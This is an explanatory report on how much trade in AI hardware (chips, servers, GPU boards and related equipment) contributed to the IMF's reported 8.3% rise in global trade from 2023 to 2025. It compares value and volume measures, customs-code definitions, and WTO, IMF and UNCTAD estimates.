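# How much AI hardware contributed to the rise in global trade from 2023 to 2025

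## What the 8.3% figure measures

A growing part of international trade consists of AI hardware, meaning the chips, servers and data-center equipment that companies use to train and run AI models. This equipment often crosses several borders before it is used, because different economies make the chips, assemble the servers and house the finished machines. A boom in data-center construction therefore shows up in trade statistics.

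In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that global trade rose 8.3% between 2023 and 2025. IMF economists linked part of that rise to AI hardware. The size of that part depends first on whether the 8.3% measures dollars or quantities, and whether it covers goods alone or both goods and services.

The figure dates from the week of the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok, where the IMF released the autumn edition of its twice-yearly forecast report, the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), or WEO, on 13 October. According to ThaiPublica's *IMF ชี้เศรษฐกิจโลกฟื้นตัวแกร่ง* (2026), a Thai account of the launch, the IMF expected the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, 0.4 percentage points less than in 2025, and 3.4% in 2027. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, after the period that the 8.3% covers, had disrupted oil and gas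 shipments and raised energy prices, while investment in AI was supporting growth. According to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, spoke of "two big opposing forces".

### What Tenreyro said

Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, presented the WEO at a press conference in Bangkok on 13 October. According to *国际货币基金组织首席经济学家：全球经济韧性足但仍易受风险影响* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, she named two influences on the world economy. Energy and commodity prices had risen after the war, and a technology boom, mainly in AI, was pushing up both prices and activity, especially in trade and investment. ThaiPublica reported the same two points in nearly the same terms, so the general claim that AI is lifting trade is Tenreyro's own.

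The 8.3% figure is harder to attribute to Tenreyro. It appears in a second Chinese-language article published two days later, Sputnik's *國際貨幣基金組織：人工智能相關商品貿易支撐中國增長* (2026), a commentary on what the AI boom means for China. The commentary first cites Tenreyro as counting AI investment, and trade in the equipment it requires, among the main drivers of world growth. It then reports that total international trade rose 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, while trade in AI-related goods rose 29%. Excluding those goods, the overall rise was 4.6%. Sputnik credits the calculation to the IMF and does not quote Tenreyro giving it, so only the broader explanation can fairly be attributed to Tenreyro. All three numbers plausibly come from a chart in the WEO's first chapter, which covers the boom in AI trade, its concentration and its size.

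Georgieva made a similar argument the day before the launch, but about economic output rather than trade. In Reuters' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), Georgieva called the investment boom a "demand shock, an investment shock" that could add 0.5 to 1 point to growth in the region's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in emerging Asia. Trade can grow much faster or slower than output, so these estimates cannot be used to check the 8.3% figure.

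### Dollars and quantities

Trade value is what traded goods and services cost at current prices, usually in US dollars. Trade volume is trade value with price changes removed.

Suppose a country exports 100 servers at $10,000 each and 1,000 bicycles at $500 each, for a total of $1.5 million. The next year it exports 105 servers at $12,000 each, and the number and price of the bicycles stay the same. The value of its exports rises 17.3%, to $1.76 million. To find the change in volume, a statistician values the second year's exports at the first year's prices. At $10,000 a server, the total is $1.55 million, so volume rose 3.3%. The rest of the increase in value came from higher server prices.

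Nobody can reprice every shipment in the world this way. Statistical offices instead track the prices of broad groups of products, combine them into an index, and divide:

1 + volume growth = (1 + value growth) ÷ (1 + price growth)

In the example, average export prices rose 13.5%, and dividing 1.173 by 1.135 gives 1.033, the 3.3% increase. Exchange rates also affect the dollar figures. When the dollar weakens, a German machine with an unchanged price in euros costs more in dollars, so the dollar value of world trade rises even if the quantity of goods traded stays the same.

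The value and volume of trade can grow at very different rates. Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026) reports World Trade Organization (WTO) figures showing that goods trade rose 3.5% in volume and 15% in dollar value in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Average dollar prices therefore rose about 11% (1.15 / 1.035 ≈ 1.11). WTO economists pointed to expensive energy and strong demand for what they call AI-enabling goods, such as semiconductors and servers. The 8.3% figure doesn't cover these months, but they show that mistaking value growth for volume growth can overstate the increase in volume by a factor of four.

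Sputnik does not state which measure the 8.3% refers to. It uses the phrase 國際貿易總額 ("the total amount of international trade"), which Chinese writers normally use for sums of money. The phrase is evidence that the 8.3% measures value, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a journalist would probably also use it to translate a loose English expression such as "total trade".

### Goods and services

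Goods trade, also called merchandise trade, covers physical products, from crude oil to graphics chips. Services trade covers air freight, tourism, insurance, software licenses and the like. AI hardware counts as goods, but using it often counts as a service. For example, a Brazilian company that rents computing time in a Virginia data center imports a service from the United States, while the servers in that data center may have entered the United States earlier as imported goods.

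The IMF's measure of world trade volume covers both goods and services, while the WTO's best-known number covers only goods, as Keaten (2026) pointed out in the Associated Press article *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*. Trade in goods and trade in services also move separately. Between March and October 2026, the WTO raised its 2026 growth forecast for goods trade from 1.9% to 3.9%, but cut its forecast for services from 4.8% to 3.3% because the war had made aviation fuel more expensive.

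Including services in total trade makes AI hardware's contribution look smaller. If a world has $75 of goods trade and $25 of services trade, a $3 rise in AI hardware trade adds 4 percentage points to the growth of goods trade but only 3 points to the growth of total trade. Any estimate of AI hardware's contribution to the 8.3% has to use the same total that the IMF used.

### Which measure fits

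A rise of 8.3% "between 2023 and 2025" normally means that the 2025 total was 8.3% above the 2023 total. Readers can check the figure by compounding the annual growth rates for 2024 and 2025.

*IMF flags impact of US-China tariff war* (IANS, 2026) reports that the October WEO puts growth in world trade volume at 5% for 2025. The World Bank puts it at 4.1% for 2024. Together these make a two-year rise of 9.3% (1.041 × 1.05 = 1.093), which is one percentage point above the 8.3% figure, too large a difference to come from rounding. If trade grew 4.1% in 2024, a total of 8.3% would require growth of only 4.0% in 2025. Including 2023, when trade grew 0.3%, increases the difference because it raises the total to 9.6%.

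The discrepancy may come from mixing sources. The 4.1% figure is from the World Bank and the 5% figure is from the IMF, and the two institutions measure world trade differently. If trade grew 5% in 2025, a total rise of 8.3% would require growth of 3.1% in 2024, one percentage point below the World Bank's figure. That would be a large difference between two institutions' estimates for the same year, though not an absurd one.

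Growth in goods trade alone is too low to match the 8.3% figure. In October 2025 the WTO estimated that goods trade volume grew 2.8% in 2024, according to Maritime Professional's *AI Goods and Frontloading Lift World Trade in 2025*. A year later it estimated growth of 4.2% for 2025. Compounded, the two rates give 7.1%.

| Volume measure | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Two-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|
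| Goods and services | 4.1% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Goods only | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.1% |

The IMF's 8.3% is almost exactly midway between the two. Revisions could move either total toward it. In the same October 2025 release, with most of the year over, the WTO expected goods trade to grow only 2.4% in 2025. It now reports growth 1.8 points higher. Its 2.8% for 2024 may also have changed since then.

The 8.3% is unlikely to be a value figure for goods and services together. If volume rose 9.3% and value 8.3%, average dollar prices must have fallen by about 1% over the two years. That is hard to reconcile with the view of economists at UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency. They put world trade at a record $35 trillion in 2025 and warned that strong growth in value was hiding weak growth in volume, as 潘 (2026) reported in *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量* for the Chinese business outlet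 Yicai. The 8.3% is more plausible as a value figure for goods alone, because a 7.1% rise in volume and a 1.1% rise in prices would produce it.

The 29% rise in AI-related goods also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the IMF measured volume rather than value. The WTO's chief economist told reporters that trade in AI-enabling goods grew 16% in value in 2024 and 31% in 2025, according to Keaten, which compounds to 52%. If the IMF had measured value using a list of products like the WTO's, its figure should have been near 52%. Removing price increases would account for some of the difference, but so would a broader list with more slow-growing products.

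The 8.3% figure is more likely to measure volume than value, partly because the IMF usually reports world trade growth in volume terms, but this is an inference. Multiplying the figure by the dollar value of world trade assumes that it measures value. If it does, and covers all trade, UNCTAD's $35 trillion figure would mean that trade grew by about $2.7 trillion from $32.3 trillion in 2023. A volume figure can't be converted to dollars without specifying which year's prices to use.

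Sputnik's figure of 4.6% for the rise in trade without AI-related goods covers two years, 2024 and 2025. It is unrelated to the 4.6% in the October WEO, which is a forecast of growth in world trade volume for 2026 alone.

### A low starting point

Any growth figure depends on its starting year, and 2023 was a poor year for trade. Trade grew by only 0.3%, so the next two years began from a lower level than they would have after an ordinary year.

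If the 8.3% is a volume figure and trade in 2022 is set at 100, trade was 100.3 in 2023 and 108.6 in 2025. It grew by an average of 4.1% a year from 2023 to 2025. From 2022 to 2025, it grew 8.6%, or 2.8% a year. The annual rate from 2023 is higher because it leaves out growth in 2023 itself, which was only 0.3%. If trade had grown 3% in 2023 and still reached 108.6 in 2025, the rise from 2023 to 2025 would have been 5.5%.

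The final year may also inflate the result. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) described households and businesses buying early, ahead of higher tariffs, which temporarily boosted activity in early 2025.

The average of 4.1% a year is the figure to compare with the long-run trend. Two years of growth at 3% would have produced a rise of 6.1%, and two years at 4% a rise of 8.2%. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was therefore close to normal if the long-run trend is 4%, and about two percentage points above normal over the whole period if the trend is 3%. The trend depends on the years it covers. One that runs from 2010 to 2024 begins in the rebound from the financial crisis and includes the collapse of trade in the first months of the pandemic, so moving the start by a single year changes the benchmark.

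The timing of the growth suggests that it was more than a rebound. Recovery from one bad year should fade once trade has made up the lost ground. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* reported that trade had accelerated since 2023 despite repeated shocks, and projected growth of 4.6% for 2026. The IMF expected the same 4.6%, followed by 4.7% in 2027, according to IANS. A weak 2023 can explain strong growth in 2024, but it explains the even faster growth in 2025 much less well.

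## Which traded goods count as AI hardware

Customs declarations record what a product is and what it costs, but not what the buyer will use it for, so no statistical office can look up how much AI hardware crossed borders in 2025. Economists instead choose a list of product codes that they associate with AI and add up the trade in those codes. Depending on the codes chosen, the total for 2025 ranges from about 2% of world goods trade to about one-sixth of it.

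### How customs codes work

Nearly every customs office uses the Harmonized System, or HS, an international classification of goods. The first two digits of an HS code give the chapter, the first four the heading and all six the subheading. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8542 covers integrated circuits, and subheading 8542.31 covers processors and controllers. Countries can add more digits, but these differ between countries, so global counts usually use only the first six.

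Six-digit trade codes are too broad to isolate AI hardware. Subheading 8542.31, for example, covers processors for both data centers and washing machines. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, discuss this problem and find that longer codes do not always help. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, but US imports under that code are far smaller than Nvidia's chip production in Taiwan would suggest. This is probably because most GPUs reach the United States already mounted on a graphics card or inside a server, and the importer declares the card or the server.

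Two governments can also file the same goods under different codes. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan reported roughly $13 billion of trade in three computer codes combined. The United States recorded most of it under 8471.50 (processing units). Taiwan recorded more under 8471.80 (other computer units) and under 8473.30 (computer parts) than under 8471.50. Counting only 8471.50 therefore gives very different totals from the two countries' data, but adding the three codes together removes most of the difference.

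The codes change every few years. The 2022 edition of the HS split some codes for information technology, deleted others and added new ones, so statisticians must check each code against their definition again, according to a technical note from UNCTAD. For that reason, the WTO publishes the list on its data page *AI-Enabling Products* (2025) in two versions, one for the 2017 codes and one for the 2022 codes.

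### The main product groups

Most of what goes into an AI data center falls under a few tariff headings, each of which also covers goods unrelated to AI.

| HS heading | AI hardware it covers | Other goods it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8542, integrated circuits | GPUs (8542.31) and memory chips (8542.32) | Chips for phones, cars and appliances |
| 8471, computers | AI servers (8471.50) and some GPU boards (8471.80) | Laptops (8471.30), keyboards and printers' computer counterparts such as scanners |
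| 8473, parts for computers and office machines | GPU boards and memory modules (8473.30) | Gaming cards and parts for desktop PCs |
| 8517, telephones and network equipment | Switches and routers (8517.62) | Smartphones (8517.13) |
| 8486, chip-making machines | Machines that make AI chips | Machines that make other chips and display panels |
| 8504, 8415 and 8418, power and cooling | Transformers, power supplies and chillers for data centers | The same equipment for power grids, offices and shops |

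Servers are the easiest group to justify counting as AI hardware, because companies buy them for data centers, though not only for AI. Network equipment is harder to justify. A list that included all of heading 8517 would count every exported smartphone, so a careful list uses only the subheading for switches and routers. That subheading still includes equipment for ordinary office networks and home internet connections.

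### Broad and narrow lists

The WTO's category of AI-enabling goods contains roughly 100 product lines, which according to de Soyres and colleagues range from raw silicon and chip-making machines to high-end servers. WTO economists compiled the list for the *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), where they labeled it "non-exhaustive". They classify goods by six-digit product code and treat all other goods in the machinery and electronics chapters as non-AI.

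By this count, the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) puts trade in AI-enabling goods at $3.43 trillion in 2024 and $4.18 trillion in 2025. It gives no dollar figure for 2023 but puts the group's share of goods trade that year at around 13%. World goods trade was about $24 trillion in 2023, so the group was worth about $3.1 trillion. *AI is rewiring global trade* (2026), by the trade insurer Allianz Trade, uses a similar count and puts exports at $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of global trade.

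A broad list covers the supply chain from the chips in data centers back to the silicon and machines used to make them. But it also includes goods used in ordinary electronics. WTO economists attribute the rising share of AI-enabling goods in trade since 2023 partly to a recovery from weak demand for electronics in 2022 and 2023. To that extent, the growth in these goods would have happened without an AI boom.

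De Soyres and colleagues instead counted only three codes: 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. Their examples of goods in these codes are Nvidia's DGX servers, the HGX boards that hold the GPUs inside such servers, and Nvidia's graphics cards. Trade in the three codes was worth $272 billion in the first half of 2025, or roughly 2% of goods trade, up 65% from about $165 billion a year earlier. The list leaves out chips shipped on their own, network equipment, chip-making machines, and power and cooling equipment.

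UNCTAD also uses a narrow measure, at least for individual countries. Its *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown* uses the category "automatic data processing machines" to explain import growth in the United States and China. This is the HS name for the computers in heading 8471. UNCTAD compares the category with more than 5,000 other products. The HS has between 5,000 and 6,000 six-digit subheadings, so UNCTAD may have used a single subheading for servers. If it used the whole heading, its figures include laptops.

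UNCTAD uses a wider group for world trade, which it calls AI-enabling hardware. 潘 reports that this group added 6.8 percentage points to growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026. The WTO's figures for the same months imply that AI-enabling goods added about 7.1 points. These results are similar, so the two lists probably cover much the same trade.

The October WEO contains another category, "computing hardware related to AI", which appears in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). IANS quotes no product count or dollar total. IMF economists measure this hardware as net trade, meaning each economy's exports minus its imports, and name Taiwan and South Korea as the two main sources. South Korea's best-known contribution to AI hardware is memory, so the country would be unlikely to rank near the top if the IMF's list left memory out. The list probably includes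 memory chips, or at least the memory modules that customs offices file under computer parts.

| List | Products | Includes | Leaves out | Trade in 2023 | Trade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, as of March 2026 | About 100 | Chips, servers, telecoms equipment, raw silicon, chip-making machines | The rest of the machinery and electronics chapters | About $3.1 trillion | $4.18 trillion |
| De Soyres and colleagues | 3 | Servers, GPU boards, computer parts | Loose chips, networks, chip-making machines, power, cooling | No annual total | $272 billion in the first half |
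| UNCTAD, for single countries | One category | Servers and other computers | Chips, parts, networks, chip-making machines, power, cooling | No world total | No world total |
| IMF, computing hardware | No count in IANS | Probably servers and memory | Unclear | Net trade only | Net trade only |

### Signs that the WTO changed its list

The WTO has published inconsistent figures for how much trade in AI-enabling goods grew in 2025. Its economists reported 21.9% in March 2026, but by October their figure was 31%.

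Late data can raise a growth rate. But if trade in 2024 was $3.43 trillion, growth of 31% would put 2025 at $4.5 trillion and should have raised the group's share of goods trade to about 17% for the year. Instead, the share fell. It was close to 17% by the end of 2025 in the March publication, but the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, put it below 15% for the first half of 2026, after several more months of rapid growth (冯, 2026, *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限*).

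By a rough estimate from the October figures, the new group made up about 10.5% of goods trade in the first half of 2025. Keaten reports that trade in AI-enabling goods rose 67% in the first half of 2026 and accounted for 47% of the growth in goods trade. Total goods trade rose 15% in value, so the group contributed about 7.05 of those 15 percentage points. Dividing that by the group's 67% growth gives its starting share (7.05 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 10.5). The WTO had earlier given a share of 15% and a total of $1.92 trillion for the same starting period, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*, so nearly a third of the trade has dropped out of the group.

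If 10.5% held for the whole of 2025, the new group was worth about $2.8 trillion that year. Growth of 31% in 2025 and 16% in 2024 then implies about $1.8 trillion for 2023. The true totals may be even lower. 潘 reports that the WTO expects the group's share to reach 15% in 2026, almost double its 2025 share, which would put the 2025 share nearer 8% than 10.5%. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both are far from the March figure.

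WTO economists may have removed slow-growing products from the list. They may also have changed how they count, for example by leaving out goods that only pass through a port. Hong Kong mostly re-exports goods made elsewhere and supplies 11% of AI-related exports in Allianz Trade's count, so leaving out such goods could shrink the total considerably. A shorter list is the better explanation, perhaps combined with a change in counting, because removing slow-growing products would raise the growth rate by nine percentage points, which a change in counting would not obviously do.

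There may also have been an earlier change. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) put trade in AI-enabling goods at $2.3 trillion for 2023, well below the $3.1 trillion that the March 2026 share implies. Combining the $2.3 trillion for 2023 with the $4.18 trillion for 2025 would give growth of 82%, compared with about 33% from the March publication alone and 52% from the October growth rates.

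### The list behind the IMF's 29%

The IMF's three growth figures (8.3% for all trade, 29% for AI-related goods and 4.6% for the rest) show roughly how large its AI group was, even without its list of codes. Let *w* be the group's share of total trade in 2023. Total growth is then the weighted average of growth in the two parts:

29*w* + 4.6(1 − *w*) = 8.3

The solution is *w* = 0.15, or 15% of trade. Sputnik's wording could also mean that other goods contributed 4.6 percentage points to the total. In that case 29*w* = 8.3 − 4.6, and *w* is 13%.

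On either reading, the IMF used a broad list. The three codes used by de Soyres and colleagues made up only about 2% of goods trade even in 2025, and a group that small would have added about half a percentage point by growing 29%. The IMF's group looks much more like the WTO's March version, which had a 13% share in 2023. It also seems to differ from the "computing hardware related to AI" in the same WEO, which IANS quotes as saying that trade in that hardware rose "exponentially" relative to world output.

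The March figures are similar to the IMF's in both size and growth. According to the WTO, the dollar value of goods trade rose 2% in 2024 and 7% in 2025.

| Rise from 2023 to 2025 | IMF | WTO value figures, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All trade | 8.3% | About 9% |
| AI goods | 29% | About 33% |
| Everything else | 4.6% | About 5.5% |

The resemblance makes it less likely that the 8.3% is a volume figure, because a broad list of goods would by itself explain most of the gap between the IMF's 29% and the WTO's 52%.

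The match also suggests that the 8.3% covers only goods. If the total included services, a group with a 13% to 15% share would have been worth more than $4 trillion in 2023, about a third more than the WTO's broad list. The match doesn't prove either point, because the WTO figures are rounded and the March publication's volume figures for goods trade compound to 7.4%, which is also fairly close to 8.3%.

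### Hard cases

Subheading 8542.32 covers memory chips, whether they are for phones or AI servers. The WTO's list includes semiconductors, so it covers both. De Soyres and colleagues exclude memory chips shipped on their own but count those already installed in servers, because the server's price includes their cost.

A trade code that covers both AI hardware and other goods can still measure growth in AI hardware accurately if trade in the other goods stays flat. Suppose a country exports $80 million of phone memory and $20 million of server memory under one code, and the server part doubles. Exports under the code rise by $20 million, all of it from servers, even though phone memory is still two-thirds of the total. But if phone memory also recovers to $90 million after a bad year, exports under the code rise by $30 million, and a third of that has nothing to do with servers. This is a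 real concern for 2023 to 2025 because the electronics market was weak in 2023.

Nvidia sells its GeForce cards mainly to people who play video games, though the cards can also train small AI models. De Soyres and colleagues use them as the example product for code 8473.30, so even their list of three codes, designed to capture AI data centers, includes gaming equipment. They acknowledge that their measure may be too high for this reason, and too low because it omits relevant goods under other codes.

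**Transformers.** Large data centers need transformers, but customs offices classify them with those used in housing estates and steelworks. The two narrow lists leave them out. Including them would make the list more complete but the total less informative, because transformers bought for a government program to renew the power grid would then look like AI investment. It is better to list transformers on a separate line, which readers can add to the total or ignore.

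**Chip-making machines.** According to 冯, the WTO's category includes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. A factory may use one for years, to make car chips as well as AI chips. A machine exported in 2025 therefore reflects what a chip maker expects to sell later, while an exported server reflects a data center's current demand. De Soyres and colleagues find that much of the growth in the WTO's broad category came from chip-making equipment, and conclude that the category may somewhat overstate trade that directly supports advanced AI. Including the machines makes sense when measuring all the trade the AI boom has caused, but not when measuring only the hardware that runs AI models.

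### One server, several borders

Every list above, except the IMF's net measure, adds up gross trade, which counts a product each time it crosses a border. AI hardware crosses many borders. For example, a South Korean company makes memory and ships it to Taiwan, where another company packages it with GPUs and mounts them on a board. A factory in Mexico builds the board into a server, and a truck takes the server to a data center in Texas. The prices below are invented and exclude all other parts.

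| Shipment | Likely code | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, South Korea to Taiwan | 8542.32 | $20,000 |
| GPU board, Taiwan to Mexico | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | $150,000 |
| Server, Mexico to the United States | 8471.50 | $200,000 |
| **Gross trade** | | **$370,000** |

The buyer in Texas pays $200,000, but world trade rises by $370,000. The memory accounts for $60,000 of that increase, because its $20,000 cost is part of all three prices. The $130,000 that Taiwanese companies add counts twice, and the $50,000 added in Mexico counts once.

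The trade recorded for this server also depends on the list used. The total is $370,000 under a broad list that includes memory, and $350,000 under the three-code list, which excludes the first shipment. Counting heading 8471 alone gives $200,000 if the exporter declares the board as a computer part, and $350,000 if the exporter declares it as a computer unit.

Measuring net trade avoids the repetition. South Korea's net exports are $20,000, Taiwan's are $130,000 and Mexico's are $50,000, which together equal the $200,000 that the United States imports. But each economy's figure depends on which goods are on the list. If memory is left off, South Korea disappears from the table and Taiwan's net exports for the same server rise to $150,000.

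Repeated counting inflates the level of trade more than its growth. If companies build twice as many servers along the same route, every row doubles and the growth rate is correct. But a change in the route distorts the growth rate. Suppose the server used to go straight from a factory in Taiwan to the United States. Gross trade was then $220,000 for the memory and the finished server. Moving the final assembly to Mexico raises it to $370,000, an increase of 68%, even though no more servers are built. Such a shift may have affected the figures for 2023 to 2025. De Soyres and colleagues found that Mexico's imports of these goods grew strongly from a low level, with a significant portion coming from Taiwan, and that Mexico largely assembles such hardware for the US market.

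It is hard to say how much repeated counting inflates the world total. Allianz Trade classifies 76% of AI-related exports as intermediate inputs, goods that companies build into other products, so the effect could be large. Removing it requires input-output tables, which trace how much each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. These tables are published late and use broad industry categories, so they can't isolate a product as specific as a GPU board.

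Gross trade is, however, the right measure for calculating AI hardware's share of the 8.3%, because total world trade is also a gross figure, in which car parts and crude oil are counted each time they cross a border. Dividing net trade in AI hardware by growth in gross world trade would understate its contribution.

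## How much of the growth in trade came from AI hardware

AI hardware accounted for roughly half of the growth in goods trade between 2023 and 2025 if it includes a broad list of products, but probably less than a fifth if it includes only servers, GPU boards and computer parts. Both estimates use a formula that combines a product group's size at the start of the period with its growth.

### The contribution formula

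Contribution to growth = starting share of trade × growth of the group

Share of growth = contribution to growth ÷ growth of total trade

Suppose a country exports $10 million of chips and $90 million of other goods. The next year its chip exports rise 50%, to $15 million. Chips were 10% of exports in the first year, so they add 5 percentage points to the growth of total exports (10% × 50%). Their share of that growth depends on how much exports of other goods change.

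| Growth of other goods | Growth of total exports | Contribution of chips | Chips' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5 points | 36% |
| 3% | 7.7% | 5 points | 65% |
| −3% | 2.3% | 5 points | 217% |

Chip exports grow equally fast in all three rows. In the last row, their share of export growth exceeds 100% because their increase outweighs a fall in all other exports. A high share can come from a boom in chips, weakness elsewhere or both, and the contribution in percentage points helps distinguish these cases.

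### Growth in 2024

The dollar value of goods trade rose 2% in 2024, from about $24.1 trillion to $24.5 trillion. According to the WTO's March 2026 figures, trade in AI-enabling goods grew 9.6%, from $3.1 trillion, or about 13% of all goods trade, to $3.43 trillion. These goods contributed about 1.25 percentage points of the 2% growth, or a little over 60%.

That share is very uncertain, because WTO economists round total growth to a whole number and give the 13% starting share only as an approximation. If total growth was 2.5% and the starting share was 13.5%, AI-enabling goods accounted for about a third of the growth. If the figures were 1.5% and 12.5%, AI-enabling goods accounted for more than all of it, and trade in other goods shrank.

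The WTO's October 2026 figures, which seem to use a shorter list of goods, also imply that AI hardware accounted for about 60% of trade growth. Trade in the AI-enabling goods on that list grew 16% in 2024. Working back from their estimated 10.5% share of trade in 2025 gives a starting share of only about 7.5%, so they contributed about 1.2 percentage points to trade growth in 2024.

On both lists, the share is high mainly because trade in other goods grew by less than 1%. Trade in AI-enabling goods grew much more slowly in 2024 than in 2025, and part of its growth came from ordinary electronics recovering after a weak 2023.

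### Growth in 2025

According to Onyango's ScienceAfrica article on the WTO's March 2026 report, AI-enabling goods accounted for 42% of global trade growth in 2025, though they made up only a sixth of trade. The dollar totals show that the 42% refers to growth in the value of goods trade, excluding services.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. AI-enabling goods made up 14% of goods trade in 2024 and grew 21.9%, so they contributed 3.1 percentage points to its growth. That is 44% of the total if goods trade grew 7% in value, as the WTO estimates, or 43% if it grew 7.1%, as UNCTAD's *Handbook of Statistics 2026* (2026) reports. Rounding can explain the difference from 42%. Using the group's 16% share at the end of the period, instead of the starting share, would wrongly raise the result to 50%.

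AI-enabling goods' share of trade growth changed little during 2025. In October the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, put it at 42% for the first half, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025), and PYMNTS reported 43% from the same WTO publication. Trade in these goods grew nearly 20% in that half, to $1.92 trillion. Subtracting this from the annual total leaves $2.26 trillion for the second half, about 24% more than a year earlier. Growth in other goods trade also rose, from about 4% to about 5%, so the share from AI-enabling goods stayed near 44%.

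This subtraction assumes that WTO economists did not later revise the first-half figures. The resulting $2.26 trillion would have made up 16.8% of goods trade in the second half, and eTrade for all, a partnership led by UNCTAD, reports a similar share of nearly 17% by the end of 2025.

*AI-related goods lead global trade growth*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that trade in hardware used to develop and run AI grew roughly 37%, compared with 6.5% for trade as a whole. Axios' *Global trade grew in 2025 despite Trump tariffs, two reports show* (2026) gives the same 37% for 2025. The hardware's share of total growth also depends on its initial share of trade. If it started with 5% of trade, it contributed 1.9 of the 6.5 percentage points of growth, or 28%. If it started with 10%, it contributed 3.7 points, or 57%.

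McKinsey's 37% is between the WTO's growth rates and the 65% that de Soyres and colleagues found for their three codes in the first half of the year. Narrower lists concentrate on products bought for data centers, so trade in them grows faster, but it starts from a smaller share of total trade.

Other assessments are less precise. World Bank economists call AI-enabling goods "a major driver" of trade's unexpected strength since 2023. The World Bank's *Trade Watch* (2026) attributes the growth of goods trade in 2025 to demand for AI-related products, low shipping costs, and supply chains that adapted to policy changes. According to Channelwise's account of UNCTAD's April 2026 update, trade in AI products and other information technology drove much of manufacturing's expansion in 2025. These descriptions are all compatible with a share near 42%, but also with 30% or 60%.

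### Growth from 2023 to 2025

Applying the formula once, with 2023 as the starting year, is easier than combining the two annual contributions, which cannot simply be added because the second is measured against a larger total. On the WTO's March 2026 figures, AI-enabling goods made up 13% of goods trade in 2023 and grew about 33% by 2025. They therefore contributed about 4.4 percentage points of the 9.1% growth in the value of goods trade, or 48% of the growth. Because the 13% is rounded, their share of the growth could be between about 42% and 53%.

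The October 2026 figures give a slightly lower estimate. With a starting share of 7.5% and growth of 52%, the group contributed 3.9 percentage points to the growth in trade, or 43% of the total. This estimate is weaker because Staiger gave growth rates without dollar totals. If the group's share in 2025 was nearer 8% than 10.5%, as 潘's article suggests, it accounted for only about a third of the growth in trade.

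The starting share and the growth rate must come from the same list. Combining the 13% share from March with the 52% growth from October gives a contribution of 6.8 points, or about three-quarters of the growth in goods trade, which is higher than the result from any single list.

The IMF figures that Sputnik reported don't include the share of the 8.3% rise that came from AI-related goods, but the growth rates imply one. If the 4.6% is the growth rate of all other trade, AI-related goods made up 15% of trade at the start and grew 29%, so they contributed 4.4 percentage points, or 53% of the rise.

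If the 4.6 is the number of percentage points that other trade contributed to the 8.3% growth, AI-related goods contributed the remaining 3.7 points, or 45% of the rise. If the 4.6 is a growth rate, 3.7 points is how much faster total trade grew than trade without AI-related goods. AI-related goods then contributed more than 3.7 points, because other goods started with only 85% of trade and their 4.6% growth added only 3.9 points to the total.

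The calculation works for either value or volume, as long as all three rates use the same measure.

The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the opening chapter of the April World Economic Outlook, reports that fast growth in technology exports offset slowing growth in other exports. Its chart covers only China and nine other Asian economies, so it cannot show AI hardware's share of world trade growth either. The chart also counts every product in chapter 85 of the Harmonized System as technology, including phones, batteries and televisions.

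| Period | Figures used | Coverage | Contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WTO, March 2026 | Goods, value | About 1.25 points | About 60%, very uncertain |
| First half of 2025 | WTO, October 2025 | Goods, value | About 2.7 points | 42% to 43%, as reported |
| 2025 | WTO, March 2026 | Goods, value | 3.1 points | 42%, as reported |
| 2023 to 2025 | WTO, March 2026 | Goods, value | 4.4 points | About 48% |
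| 2023 to 2025 | WTO, October 2026 | Goods, value | About 3.9 points | About 43%, perhaps a third |
| 2023 to 2025 | IMF, October 2026 | Unclear | 3.7 to 4.4 points | 45% to 53% |

The IMF and March WTO estimates overlap almost completely, which makes an arithmetic error less likely. But both rely on broad lists of products, some of which may not have ended up in data centers.

### Chips, servers and other equipment

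The first half of 2025 is the best period for splitting the total because two counts cover the same months. Trade in the WTO's broad group rose from about $1.60 trillion to $1.92 trillion, and trade in the three codes that de Soyres and colleagues counted rose from $165 billion to $272 billion. If the WTO's list includes all three codes, subtracting the smaller figures from the larger ones gives a rough split.

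| Group | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Growth | Contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, GPU boards and computer parts | $0.17 trillion | $0.27 trillion | 65% | 0.9 points | 14% |
| Other AI-enabling goods | $1.44 trillion | $1.65 trillion | 15% | 1.8 points | 29% |
| All other goods | $10.5 trillion | $10.9 trillion | 4% | 3.5 points | 57% |
| **All goods** | **$12.1 trillion** | **$12.8 trillion** | **6.2%** | **6.2 points** | **100%** |

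Servers, boards and parts made up a tenth of the broad group at the start but accounted for a third of its growth. If their share of that growth was the same over the full two years, they accounted for about 16% of the growth in goods trade from 2023 to 2025. This estimate is extrapolated from six months of data, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

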